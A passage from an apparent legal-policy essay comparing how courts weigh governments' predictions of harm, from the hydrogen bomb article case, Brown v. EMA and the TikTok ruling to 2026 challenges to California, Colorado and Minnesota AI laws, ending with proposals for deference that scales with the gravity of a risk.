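In September 1979 another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb. The next day the government gave up trying to stop Morland's article, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole 1979). Babcock and O'Toole also report that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic government scientists of helping the writers, who insisted they had used only public information. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days (*The H-Bomb Case*), and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

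The case is weak authority for later governments because no appeals court ever ruled on Warren's reasoning, which was one trial judge's preliminary view based on written statements.

It also shows why restrictions on information are fragile. A ban on an antibiotic keeps most of its effect if a few farmers ignore it, but a secret is lost once one newspaper prints it. The fraction of the danger that the rule removes, *e* in the formula from the first section, can fall almost to zero overnight. A government that wants to suppress dangerous information therefore has to show that the information is still secret and that an order against one publisher will keep it secret.

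### California's ban on violent games

In 2005 California banned shops from selling or renting violent video games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The law covered games that let players kill, maim or sexually assault an image of a human being, if the game was also patently offensive by community standards of what is suitable for minors and had no serious value for them. The industry sued before the law took effect.

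In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's law restricting violent video games. Justice Scalia wrote for five justices that the First Amendment protects video games because they communicate ideas, as books and films do. Software can therefore be speech, though this does not settle whether the output of an AI system is. Because the law restricted games for their content, it had to pass strict scrutiny, which required California to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it.

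California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children. It argued that it did not need such proof, because the legislature could predict the harm from competing studies. The majority replied that courts allow such predictions when a law is content-neutral and faces only intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", so ambiguous evidence is not enough.

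### Correlation, loud noises and Bugs Bunny

The majority objected that nearly all of the research showed only correlation, which could mean that aggressive children choose violent games, and that the effects it did find were small. For example, children made louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game, or were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Craig Anderson, the psychologist whose work California mainly relied on, had testified in a similar case that violent television had effects of about the same size. He had also found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and from a picture of a gun.

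Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the majority had treated the research unfairly. In some experiments, researchers had randomly assigned people to violent or non-violent games, which does test causation. Other studies had followed children over time and linked heavy play to more physical aggression within months. Medical and psychological associations had reviewed the research and concluded that the risk was significant. Breyer admitted that he lacked the expertise to say who was right and would have deferred to the legislature. Scalia answered that a judge who cannot say whether the state's studies are right cannot find that the state has passed strict scrutiny.

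Breyer was right that the evidence went beyond correlation. But the randomised experiments mostly measured behaviour in a laboratory, and California needed to show serious harm outside it. The majority wrote that proof of games causing aggression "would at least be a beginning", so California would also have had to show that the harm was substantial.

### Why leaving cartoons alone mattered

California had not restricted cartoons, films or books, although its own expert thought some of them had the same effects. The majority called the law "wildly underinclusive" and considered this enough to defeat it. An underinclusive rule leaves similar harms alone, which makes judges suspect that the state simply dislikes a particular kind of speech. This reasoning resembles the use of comparators in the worship cases. The law also let any parent, aunt or uncle buy the games for a child, which the majority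 thought was a strange way to treat something dangerous.

Underinclusiveness also limits what a rule can achieve. Suppose that without any controls a child would spend one hour a week on violent games and three hours on television that is equally harmful. Most shops already followed the industry's age ratings, and a federal survey found that only about 20% of under-17s who tried could still buy games rated for older players. If the ratings reduced the child's playing time by the same proportion, the law could remove at most

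*(1 × 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0.05*

or 5% of the original exposure. The majority said the state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress.

California's best defence was that the law helped parents, who could still buy the games for their children if they approved. Breyer accepted this and thought the restriction was modest. The majority objected that many parents do not mind the games, so the law enforced what the state thought parents should want.

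Justice Alito and Chief Justice Roberts agreed that the law failed, but only because its wording was too imprecise. Alito warned the court not to assume that a new technology is just like an older one, because the new technology's effects may become clear only with time. Scalia replied that the studies were about the new technology and still did not prove enough. His reply is persuasive for games that millions of children already play, but it would be less persuasive for a technology too new to have been studied.

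### Where predictive judgments come from

American courts call a legislature's forecast of harm, or of how a law will reduce it, a predictive judgment. The idea that judges should often defer to such forecasts owes much to *Turner Broadcasting*, the cable television dispute from the first section. Congress had predicted that many local stations would suffer if cable companies could refuse to carry them. In 1994, the four justices who demanded harms that were "real, not merely conjectural" also wrote that legislators must often act on inferences without complete evidence. In 1997, the court upheld the law after finding that Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.

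*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) extended this deference to national security. A federal law made it a crime to give material support to foreign groups on an official list of terrorist organisations. It applied even to teaching such groups how to settle disputes peacefully. The government predicted that peaceful help would strengthen the groups. The court upheld the law and gave weight to the government's informed judgment, because information about such threats is hard to get and the effects of particular conduct are hard to assess.

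*Holder* weakens the *Brown* majority's explanation that courts defer to forecasts only under intermediate scrutiny. As Breyer pointed out, the court had deferred in *Holder* while applying strict scrutiny to a restriction on speech. The *Brown* majority did not answer this point. The court seems to give the government some deference on national security even under strict scrutiny, but not on the psychology of children.

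### The forecast about TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The app had more than 170 million American users. ByteDance could not realistically sell it in the 270 days allowed, so the law in effect banned the app. TikTok and a group of its users sued.

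In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), decided two days before the deadline, no justice voted to strike down the law. The court assumed that the First Amendment applied and chose intermediate scrutiny, because the government's aim of keeping Americans' data from China had nothing to do with what people said on the app. The forecast had several links, and the public evidence for them varied:

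| Link in the forecast | Evidence before the court |
|---|---|
| TikTok collects sensitive data | A draft agreement with the government listed users' contacts, calendars and typing patterns |
| China could get the data | Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work, and ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China |
| China would want it | It had spent years collecting large sets of data, particularly on Americans |
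| China had already taken it through TikTok | The court cited no example |
| China would use it to do harm | Officials expected blackmail, corporate espionage and the tracking of federal employees |

TikTok's main argument against the forecast was that China was unlikely to demand the data because it had better ways to get such information. The justices answered that TikTok had given them no basis for calling the government's inference unreasonable. The lack of an example therefore did not count against the government, though it might have under *Brown*.

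### What Congress had put on record

The legislative record helped the government. A House report described five years of official attempts to deal with TikTok's data collection. President Trump had tried to restrict the app in 2020, but courts blocked the restrictions because they exceeded his powers. In 2021 and 2022 officials negotiated with ByteDance over a security agreement and concluded that its proposal would not reduce the risk enough.

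This history made the milder alternatives less convincing. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but wrote separately, explained why two of them would fail. Warnings would not protect people who had never used TikTok but whose details were in a user's contact list. A ban on sending data abroad might be impossible to enforce, because the software was so large and complex that officials might not detect violations. The majority did not need to rule out these alternatives, since intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive means. It noted that the ban would end if ByteDance gave up control.

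The government also wanted to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw on TikTok. That aim concerns content and might have triggered strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court did not decide whether it did, because the House report dealt overwhelmingly with data and the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. The Court was also reluctant to search for hidden motives in a law that had passed by 352 votes to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

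The government had also offered classified evidence, but the justices did not use it. Gorsuch welcomed this, because TikTok's lawyers had not seen the evidence and could not respond to it. A government with secret intelligence about a danger may therefore need enough public evidence to win without it.

### Whether the harm was hypothetical

TikTok's objection has some merit. Nobody showed publicly that China had ever used the app to spy on Americans, and the court accepted a possible future demand for data as grounds for closing a platform that much of the population used. Gorsuch conceded that predicting what a foreign adversary will do requires "large elements of prophecy". He did not know whether the law would work, since China might replace TikTok with another source of data. He also seriously doubted that the law was content-neutral, and complained that the court had only two weeks to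 decide.

A government that waits for proof of espionage may never get it, because successful espionage is secret, and nobody can take data back once China has copied it. The US government also had direct evidence of China's legal power and past behaviour, so its forecast was more than conjecture. But this reasoning could apply to many foreign companies that collect data. The justices tried to limit it by stressing TikTok's unusual size and saying that a law aimed at anyone else would need a separate inquiry.

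TikTok went offline after the ruling but returned almost immediately, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

### Why California's forecast lost

The level of scrutiny only partly explains the difference between *Brown* and *TikTok*. The appeals court in *TikTok* assumed strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law. In the hydrogen bomb case, Warren issued a prior restraint, the kind of order American courts distrust most.

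The size of the feared harm mattered too. Warren feared nuclear war, and the government in *TikTok* feared a foreign power spying on tens of millions of people. California feared that children would become more aggressive, but its studies measured effects that the majority considered trivial. Those studies may have hurt its case, because researchers can look for a harm that is supposedly already happening to millions of children, and small results suggest that the harm is small. Warren did not face such evidence, since nobody could measure the effect of a hydrogen bomb that another country had not yet built.

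This gives governments a reason not to measure a risk, because they may do better in court with no measurements than with weak ones. Judges can reduce the problem by asking whether the government could have tested its forecast. California could test its forecast about violent video games, and the tests gave it little support. The government in *TikTok* could not easily observe Chinese intelligence, but it did examine the app, Chinese law and ByteDance's conduct.

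The governments also differed in how well they justified singling out one target. A legislature may address only part of a problem, but it needs a reason for choosing that part. The Supreme Court contrasted TikTok with the games in *Brown*. Other apps collect similar data, but few combine TikTok's scale with control by a foreign adversary. California had no comparable reason for restricting games but not equally harmful cartoons.

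### Age checks and talk therapy

A later ruling affects which test a forecast has to meet. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. It applied a less strict test than it had used for a similar federal law in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service. The majority thought that proving one's age was a modest burden and that websites already used established ways of checking it, according to Howe (2025) in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*.

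California's law probably would have failed even under *Paxton*. States may keep some sexual material from children, and the *Paxton* majority treated the effect on adults as incidental to that power. *Brown* held that states have no similar power over violent material. Breyer complained in 2011 that a state could ban selling a 13-year-old a magazine with a nude picture but not an extremely violent game. *Paxton* leaves that difference in place.

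In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court treated Colorado's conversion therapy ban as a limit on speech and sent it back for strict scrutiny. Colorado said that mounting evidence associated the therapy with depression and suicide attempts. The justices did not decide whether this evidence was enough. After *Brown*, evidence of an association alone may not satisfy strict scrutiny. The majority also rejected Colorado's comparison with malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that the professional's mistake caused an injury.

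In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), edited by Barnett and Blackman, the majority explains when a law restricts speech only as a side effect of regulating conduct. This can happen when the speech is closely tied to a crime, such as an offer to sell illegal goods. It can also happen when the law has nothing to do with the message, as when a ban on outdoor fires stops someone from burning a flag in protest.

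The ban on publishing instructions for a DNA synthesiser, from the first section, does not fit the fire example because it targets what the newsletter says. The state would have a better argument that the instructions are closely tied to a crime, since most readers could not legally own the machine. Colorado could not argue this because clients may lawfully try to change the behaviour they want to discuss. But the majority warned that a broad exception could also cover "teaching or protesting", and a newsletter that explains how a machine works is close to teaching.

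The state could also point out that its ban applies to everyone who publishes instructions, whatever they think of home genetics. Colorado had let counsellors express one view but not the opposite one, which the majority considered especially serious. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Kagan, who joined the majority, thought a law that applied regardless of viewpoint would raise a harder question.

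## The first court cases on AI rules

Several American courts reviewed laws on AI in 2026, but none appears to have decided whether the risk of an AI catastrophe can justify a restriction. The most informative case is *xAI v. Bonta*, in which Elon Musk's AI company is trying to block a California law that requires companies to publish information about their training data, the material from which AI models learn. The First Amendment limits such requirements as well as restrictions on sales, like the one in California's video game law.

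### What developers must disclose

Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Before offering a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, a developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data online. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the court's order, including the 12 topics that the summary must cover. Developers must state:

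- who supplied or owns the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- what types of data there are, roughly how many data points, and how they serve the system's purpose;
- whether they include copyrighted or patented material, personal information or aggregate information about consumers;
- when the developer collected and first used them, whether and why it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

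Developers don't have to publish the datasets themselves. The law has no exemption for small companies and no penalty of its own, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and have posted their summaries, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI.

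### Three tests for compelled speech

In the United States, a government that makes a company publish information about its products is regulating the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court might apply, including those from *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*, two U.S. Supreme Court cases from the 1980s.

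| Test | When it applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when the state dictates what someone says | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | To commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | To commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

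Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*, so the choice of test can decide a case. Judges disagree about when *Zauderer* applies. Some have applied it to many kinds of product information, including cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. Others would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

### Why the judge left the law in force

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for central California, refused.

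Bernal first decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. Before relying on a model, for example, someone might want to know whether its developer had trained it on certain medical data. xAI argued that California's real aim was to root out bias and so influence what Grok says. Bernal replied that the wording xAI cited came from a group that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggested such an aim.

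He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, which would have supported using the *Zauderer* test. But the U.S. Supreme Court has rarely applied that test outside misleading advertising, so he chose *Central Hudson*, a form of intermediate scrutiny.

xAI then lost largely for lack of evidence. It doubted that the summaries had any value for consumers, but Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that nobody could use them to evaluate a model. He accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. However, PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that xAI had not described its own secrets specifically enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

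The vagueness argument failed for similar reasons. xAI said the law did not define "dataset", but it had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. xAI also asked whether it would have to describe systems licensed from others, but did not say that it had any.

In most of the earlier cases the government had to defend a forecast of harm, but here xAI relied on an unproven forecast that rivals would learn something valuable from its summary. American courts can receive confidential evidence under seal, so xAI could offer proof without giving the secret away.

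### Why xAI could still win

Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, but not yet a likelihood. The company might prove at trial that such general summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that California demanded more than it needed. Satisfying consumers' curiosity is generally not a substantial enough interest on its own to justify such a requirement.

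The burden of proof would also shift. xAI had to justify an injunction, but under *Central Hudson*, California has to justify the law, so the same gaps in evidence that helped the state in March could hurt it at trial.

The summaries that companies have posted support arguments on both sides. OpenAI's lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly broad. A rival would learn little from these lists, which weakens the trade secret claim, but a consumer might not learn much either. If California required more detail, the summaries would be more useful, but xAI's objection would be stronger.

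### The appeal

xAI took the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes its description of Bernal's decision as "flawed from top to bottom". The company wants strict scrutiny. California wants a less demanding test, on the ground that the summaries are factual information about a product. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, compares them to an ingredient label and asks the court to apply *Zauderer*.

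At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard for California because consumers might be interested in almost any fact about a product. The state can point to the limits in *Zauderer*, which excludes opinions, controversial statements and undue burdens, but those limits help only if the court applies that test.

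Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused his proceedings until the appeal ends. The appeals judges are deciding only whether to block the law for now, but they may settle which test applies in the process.

### What the appeal could mean for catastrophic-risk laws

AB 2013 is a consumer transparency law, so Bernal had no reason to weigh catastrophic risk, and the ruling will not show how much evidence of a possible catastrophe a government needs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are much closer to that subject. They require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. No court appears to have ruled on either law. In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold treated both as laws that the xAI case might affect. Transformer's *The lawsuit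 that could kill all AI transparency laws*, published in July, did the same and added Illinois's SB 315.

These laws may be harder to defend than AB 2013 if they require companies to make judgments as well as report facts. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, and blocked it because companies had to "opine on" those risks. A developer that has to assess whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon could raise the same objection. The state might reply that the developer is describing its own product and tests. In a 2024 case about social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a law can require companies to disclose policies they already have, and a safety framework might be such a policy.

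Scientific uncertainty can make the problem worse. In 2018 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial topic. Lower courts have since had to decide whether a dispute among scientists also makes a statement controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring shops to tell customers about radiation from mobile phones, although people disagreed about the danger. But courts have struck down cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

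On that approach, courts do not apply the most lenient standard when the science is uncertain. In the gene technology case, the German Constitutional Court instead counted unsettled science in parliament's favour. Experts also disagree about catastrophic AI risk, so a law that forced developers to warn of disaster would probably face a stricter standard than one that made them publish test results.

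A narrow win for California might still leave other transparency laws open to challenge. According to Transformer, if the Ninth Circuit endorses *Central Hudson*, companies will have a stronger basis for suing over disclosure rules and may delay them. Benjamin Rashkovich, one of the lawyers who worked on the brief for California, expects the state to win. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief, compared the lawsuit to an existential risk because a loss for California is unlikely but would be very damaging.

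xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, and the federal Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts it as the first win for the department's AI task force. The dispute concerned discrimination. As LexisNexis (2026) explains, the Colorado law exempted AI tools that promote diversity or make up for past discrimination, and the department argued that this exemption violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. As in the American worship cases, the challengers turned an exemption against the rule.

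### Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools

The harm was much less speculative in Minnesota. People were using AI tools to turn ordinary photos of real people into fake nudes, and the state cited a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material from products such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. Minnesota responded with the first law of its kind in the country, which took effect on 1 August 2026. It bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo does not. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that only one legislator voted against the law.

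xAI argues that the ban is overbroad and restricts speech because of its content. Its critics include people with little sympathy for the company. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) points out that the ban is not limited to images made without consent, so it could apply when an adult edits a photo of herself. Minnesota's highest court had previously upheld a law on sharing intimate images without consent and explained in detail why it passed strict scrutiny. Techdirt thinks the legislature ignored that guidance. The Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported an early version of the bill but said the final one failed to balance free speech against victims' need for a remedy.

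The state might answer that a developer cannot easily check whether the person in a photo has consented. That is a fair reason for requiring strong safeguards, but xAI says the law offers no protection to a developer that has them. The penalty can reach $500,000 each time someone accesses, downloads or uses the technology. Suppose that users make a million attempts to create forbidden images and a filter stops 99.9% of them. The developer could still owe up to

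*1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) × $500,000 = $500 million*

The no-fault liability in Germany's gene technology act covered only neighbours' actual losses.

None of these objections decided the early rulings. xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July, nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused because the delay suggested the harm was not immediate. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* says he again relied mainly on the delay, found no irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

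The company appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended the law during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons. Courts normally consider a company's chances of success before suspending a law, so the judges may have had doubts about this one.

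Delay does not always count so heavily against a challenger. California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024 and xAI waited 15 months to sue, but Bernal still examined its chances of winning. Frank's approach encourages companies to sue early, when nobody has seen how a law works and both sides have little evidence. In Minnesota, the law took effect and then stopped two months later, and no court published a view on whether the legislature had tailored it well enough.

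### The order to withdraw two Anthropic models

The federal government has restricted advanced models more directly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the government's recent actions as a licensing system in practice. An executive order from the same month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

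It is unclear whether Anthropic or anyone else asked a court to review the withdrawal. The order lasted only 19 days, and American courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over. They make an exception for short-lived measures that the government is likely to repeat. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export control decisions from the general statute that lets courts review federal agencies, so a challenger would probably have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

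Export controls on software have raised constitutional problems before. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code online. A Ninth Circuit panel held that the rule was an unlawful prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. Bernstein had also written his code to communicate ideas to other scientists. A company that sells access to a model would have to show that the restriction affects speech in a similar way.

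The government's evidence is also hard to examine. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of its framework for testing models. A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued in Washington for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In the TikTok case, the government had enough public evidence to win without its classified material. The watchdog's suit might reveal whether the same is true here, but it concerns access to information, so the court need not decide whether the government was right to make Anthropic withdraw the models.

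## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Until a court rules on catastrophic AI risk, the older cases are the best guide to how judges would treat it. The table compares 16 rules. It leaves out the collider suits, which did not involve a restriction, and the American workplace vaccination rule, which failed because the agency lacked the power to make it.

| Rule | Right or interest | Test | Evidence of danger | Evidence that the rule works | Tailoring | Result |
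|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on virginiamycin | Trade | Manifest error | Studies of parts of the causal chain | Follows from the same studies | Only drugs also used on people; provisional | Upheld |
| EU limits on neonicotinoids | Trade, property | Manifest error | Agency found high acute risk | Brief look at effects | Greenhouses exempt | Upheld |
| EU limits on fipronil | Trade, property | Manifest error | Did not decide the case | No comparison with doing nothing | Greenhouses and some seeds exempt | Mostly annulled |
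| German gene technology act | Work, property, research | Proportionality | Assumed "basic risk" | Reasoning, no measurements | Approved crops stayed legal | Upheld |
| German night curfew | Liberty, family life | Proportionality with tenability review | Daily hospital data | Model: R falls by 0.1 | Trigger, exemptions, expiry date | Upheld |
| Bavarian stay-at-home order | Liberty | Proportionality | Infection data | No account of what it added to contact limits | Covered people sitting alone | Struck down |
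| Newfoundland travel ban | Movement | Oakes | Deaths elsewhere, vulnerable population | Model: 95% fewer infections than with normal travel | Exemptions on request | Upheld |
| California worship cap, May 2020 | Religion | Deference to officials | General evidence on crowds | Same evidence | Similar secular events also limited | Left in force |
| New York worship caps | Religion | Strict scrutiny | Rising infections, none traced to these congregations | Expert statements | Same cap for large and small buildings | Blocked |
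| California limit on home gatherings | Religion | Strict scrutiny | Uncontested expert testimony | No proof that precautions would fail | Shops and salons freer | Blocked for worship |
| South African tobacco ban | Dignity, trade, property | Rights test | Overloaded hospitals, disputed studies of smokers | None that quitting briefly helps | Total ban | Struck down |
| New Zealand quarantine lottery | Entering one's country | Justified limits on rights | Modelled deaths | Strong for quarantine, none for the lottery | Narrow emergency route | Lottery unlawful |
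| New Zealand vaccination order | Refusing medical treatment | Justified limits on rights | Omicron wave | No estimate of extra vaccinations | Police and defence staff only | Struck down |
| Order against the hydrogen bomb article | Press | Exception to the ban on prior restraint | Officials' statements | Disputed whether the secret was still secret | One article | Injunction granted |
| California video game law | Speech | Strict scrutiny | Small, disputed effects | Shops already followed ratings | Films and cartoons left alone | Struck down |
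| TikTok law | Speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Chinese law and conduct, no known misuse | A sale would end Chinese control | One app named; ban ends on sale | Upheld |

### What the winning rules had in common

Of the eight rules that failed at least in part, only California's video game law failed mainly because the state could not show a serious harm. Six of the others were pandemic rules, and the courts accepted that the virus was dangerous. Those governments lost because they could not show what the particular rule added, or why a milder or more even-handed one would not have been enough.

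When a rule survived, the government could usually explain how it would reduce the danger. A curfew keeps guests from reaching a party, and a sale takes TikTok out of the reach of Chinese intelligence law. The hydrogen bomb order is an exception, because the judge never established that stopping one magazine would keep the secret. The evidence of danger was not consistently better for the rules that survived. Germany's parliament could assume a risk from modified crops that nobody had demonstrated, and the American government had no public example of China misusing TikTok's data.

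Many of the rules that courts upheld also had limits, such as the curfew's expiry date. It is hard to say how much the limits helped, because a mild rule needs less justification anyway. The video game law was also mild, since parents could still buy the games, but it was struck down.

### How much depends on the legal test

In some pairs of cases, a court applied the same test but reached different results because the governments' evidence or reasons differed. The EU's General Court ruled on restrictions on neonicotinoids and fipronil on the same day. It upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions but largely annulled those on fipronil, because the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting and not acting. Germany's Federal Administrative Court likewise struck down Bavaria's stay-at-home order and upheld Saxony's contact limits on the same day.

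The Texas age-check law comes closest to showing how the level of scrutiny alone affects the outcome. Three courts each applied a different level to the same law, and it failed only under the strictest. The South African tobacco ban also passed one test and failed another, but the second group of challengers had better experts, which may help explain the different result.

The test matters most when nobody knows whether a milder rule would work, because it then determines who loses. In Germany the challenger generally loses, because courts reject a rule as unnecessary only if a milder one would clearly work as well. In the American worship cases of late 2020 and 2021, the state lost. California's limit on home gatherings would probably have passed the German test, since the only expert testimony favoured the state.

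EU law is somewhere in between. In the *Nordic Info* judgment on Belgium's travel ban, the Court of Justice held that a state must produce evidence that it analysed whether its measure was suitable, necessary and proportionate, but does not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would have worked.

### Checking the pattern against more cases

These 16 rules come from prominent disputes rather than a random sample. They can show why judges ruled as they did, but the even split between success and failure is not evidence of how often governments win.

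A much larger collection is the University of Trento's database of pandemic rulings, built with support from the World Health Organization. *COVID-19 Litigation* (Iamiceli and Cafaggi, 2024) counts 1,973 cases in it from more than 80 jurisdictions up to December 2022. The project also chose its cases, favouring supreme courts and rulings likely to influence others, and it does not claim that they are statistically representative. Spain accounts for 590 of the cases, or 30%. The database therefore cannot provide win rates either, but it can show whether a pattern appears in many legal systems.

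Iamiceli and Cafaggi report that courts accepted pandemic measures while uncertainty was high and later quashed similar ones when new evidence showed that alternatives would be more proportionate. Austria's Constitutional Court was an exception, striking down many measures early in the pandemic.

In *Covid-19, Human Rights, and Judicial Review in Transatlantic Perspective*, Fabbrini (2023) examined 303 decisions by top courts in the EU and the United States and found the same tightening in rulings on church closures. Iamiceli and Cafaggi say he based his dataset on theirs, so his finding is not fully independent of their work. He also found that EU courts systematically upheld mask and vaccine mandates while American courts struck some down, which he attributes to lower trust in scientific expertise in the United States. "Systematically" is too strong for masks, because Austria's Constitutional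 Court declared two mask rules unlawful in 2020.

The importance of showing that a rule works is less certain. Berger (2022), in *Proportionality, Evidence and the COVID-19-Jurisprudence in Germany*, finds that courts upheld far-reaching restrictions even where the scientific evidence that they worked was in doubt, and calls this "astonishing". Weak evidence of effectiveness may therefore help explain many of the defeats but not be enough on its own to cause a defeat.

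### Deference that rises with the danger

The EU's virginiamycin ban and South Africa's tobacco ban both involved uncertainty, but about different things. The virginiamycin ban survived review although nobody knew how likely the harm was. The tobacco ban failed because nobody knew whether it would help, even though the pandemic was plainly dangerous.

Friedman and Sangiuliano would let deference rise with the gravity and likelihood of the harm. A court would defer most when both are high, least when both are low, and to a middling degree when only one is high. It would apply this scale at every step of the Oakes test:

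1. The court defines the harm precisely and uses its gravity and likelihood to judge how important the aim is.
2. The greater the danger, the less proof the government needs that the rule will reduce it.
3. The greater the danger, the more readily the court accepts that milder measures would not be enough.
4. When the court balances benefits against costs, a graver or likelier harm makes the benefits weigh more.

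The approach differs from the German legal theorist Robert Alexy's rule that the state needs more certainty the more severely it restricts a right. Friedman and Sangiuliano object that Alexy's rule requires a reasonably clear picture of the interference, so it is less useful for a law that parliament is still drafting. Other critics add that the rule would almost never allow a severe restriction when there is serious uncertainty.

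Judges already compare gravity with likelihood in other fields. Canada's Supreme Court treated a 0.05% to 0.26% chance of transmitting HIV as a significant risk for the purposes of criminal law, but endorsed a ruling that a 1% to 2.5% chance of transmitting hepatitis C was not. If significance is simply probability times gravity, HIV must be at least

*1 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 4*

times as grave on the closest estimates, and

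*2.5 ÷ 0.05 = 50*

times on the furthest. That is a plausible judgment, but the court had studies whose estimates differed only about fivefold. Estimates of a catastrophe's probability can differ by a factor of millions.

The virginiamycin ban would probably survive. Losing a family of antibiotics would be grave and perhaps irreversible, and the studies gave the Council some evidence that it was likely. The tobacco ban is harder to judge because the result depends on how the court defines the harm. If the harm is COVID-19 overwhelming the hospitals, it is both grave and likely, and the court would relax the standard of proof at the step where the minister had no evidence. If the harm is only the extra illness that a short break from smoking could prevent, the danger is much smaller and the ban probably fails. Friedman and Sangiuliano's demand for a precise definition favours the narrower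 one, but a court that defines the harm broadly could let the gravity of the pandemic make up for how little the rule does.

The gravity of a harm can also outweigh doubts about its likelihood. On the proposed scale, an extreme harm earns moderate deference even if it is very improbable. The scale's proponents recognize the danger of letting gravity override likelihood, and they require some evidence of likelihood beyond a bare assertion, but they set no minimum probability. They also accept that their method reduces judges' discretion without eliminating it.

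### Reviewing how the government decided

Judges who cannot tell whether a rule is necessary can still examine how the government decided that it was. *The Dynamics of Proportionality* (Vyhnánek, Blechová et al., 2024) recommends this approach, known as semiprocedural review. It keeps the steps of the proportionality test but changes the questions judges ask. At the necessity step, they ask whether the government had enough reliable evidence to rule out milder measures, whether it seriously discussed necessity and the risk of going too far, and whether it has a way of finding milder measures as evidence improves.

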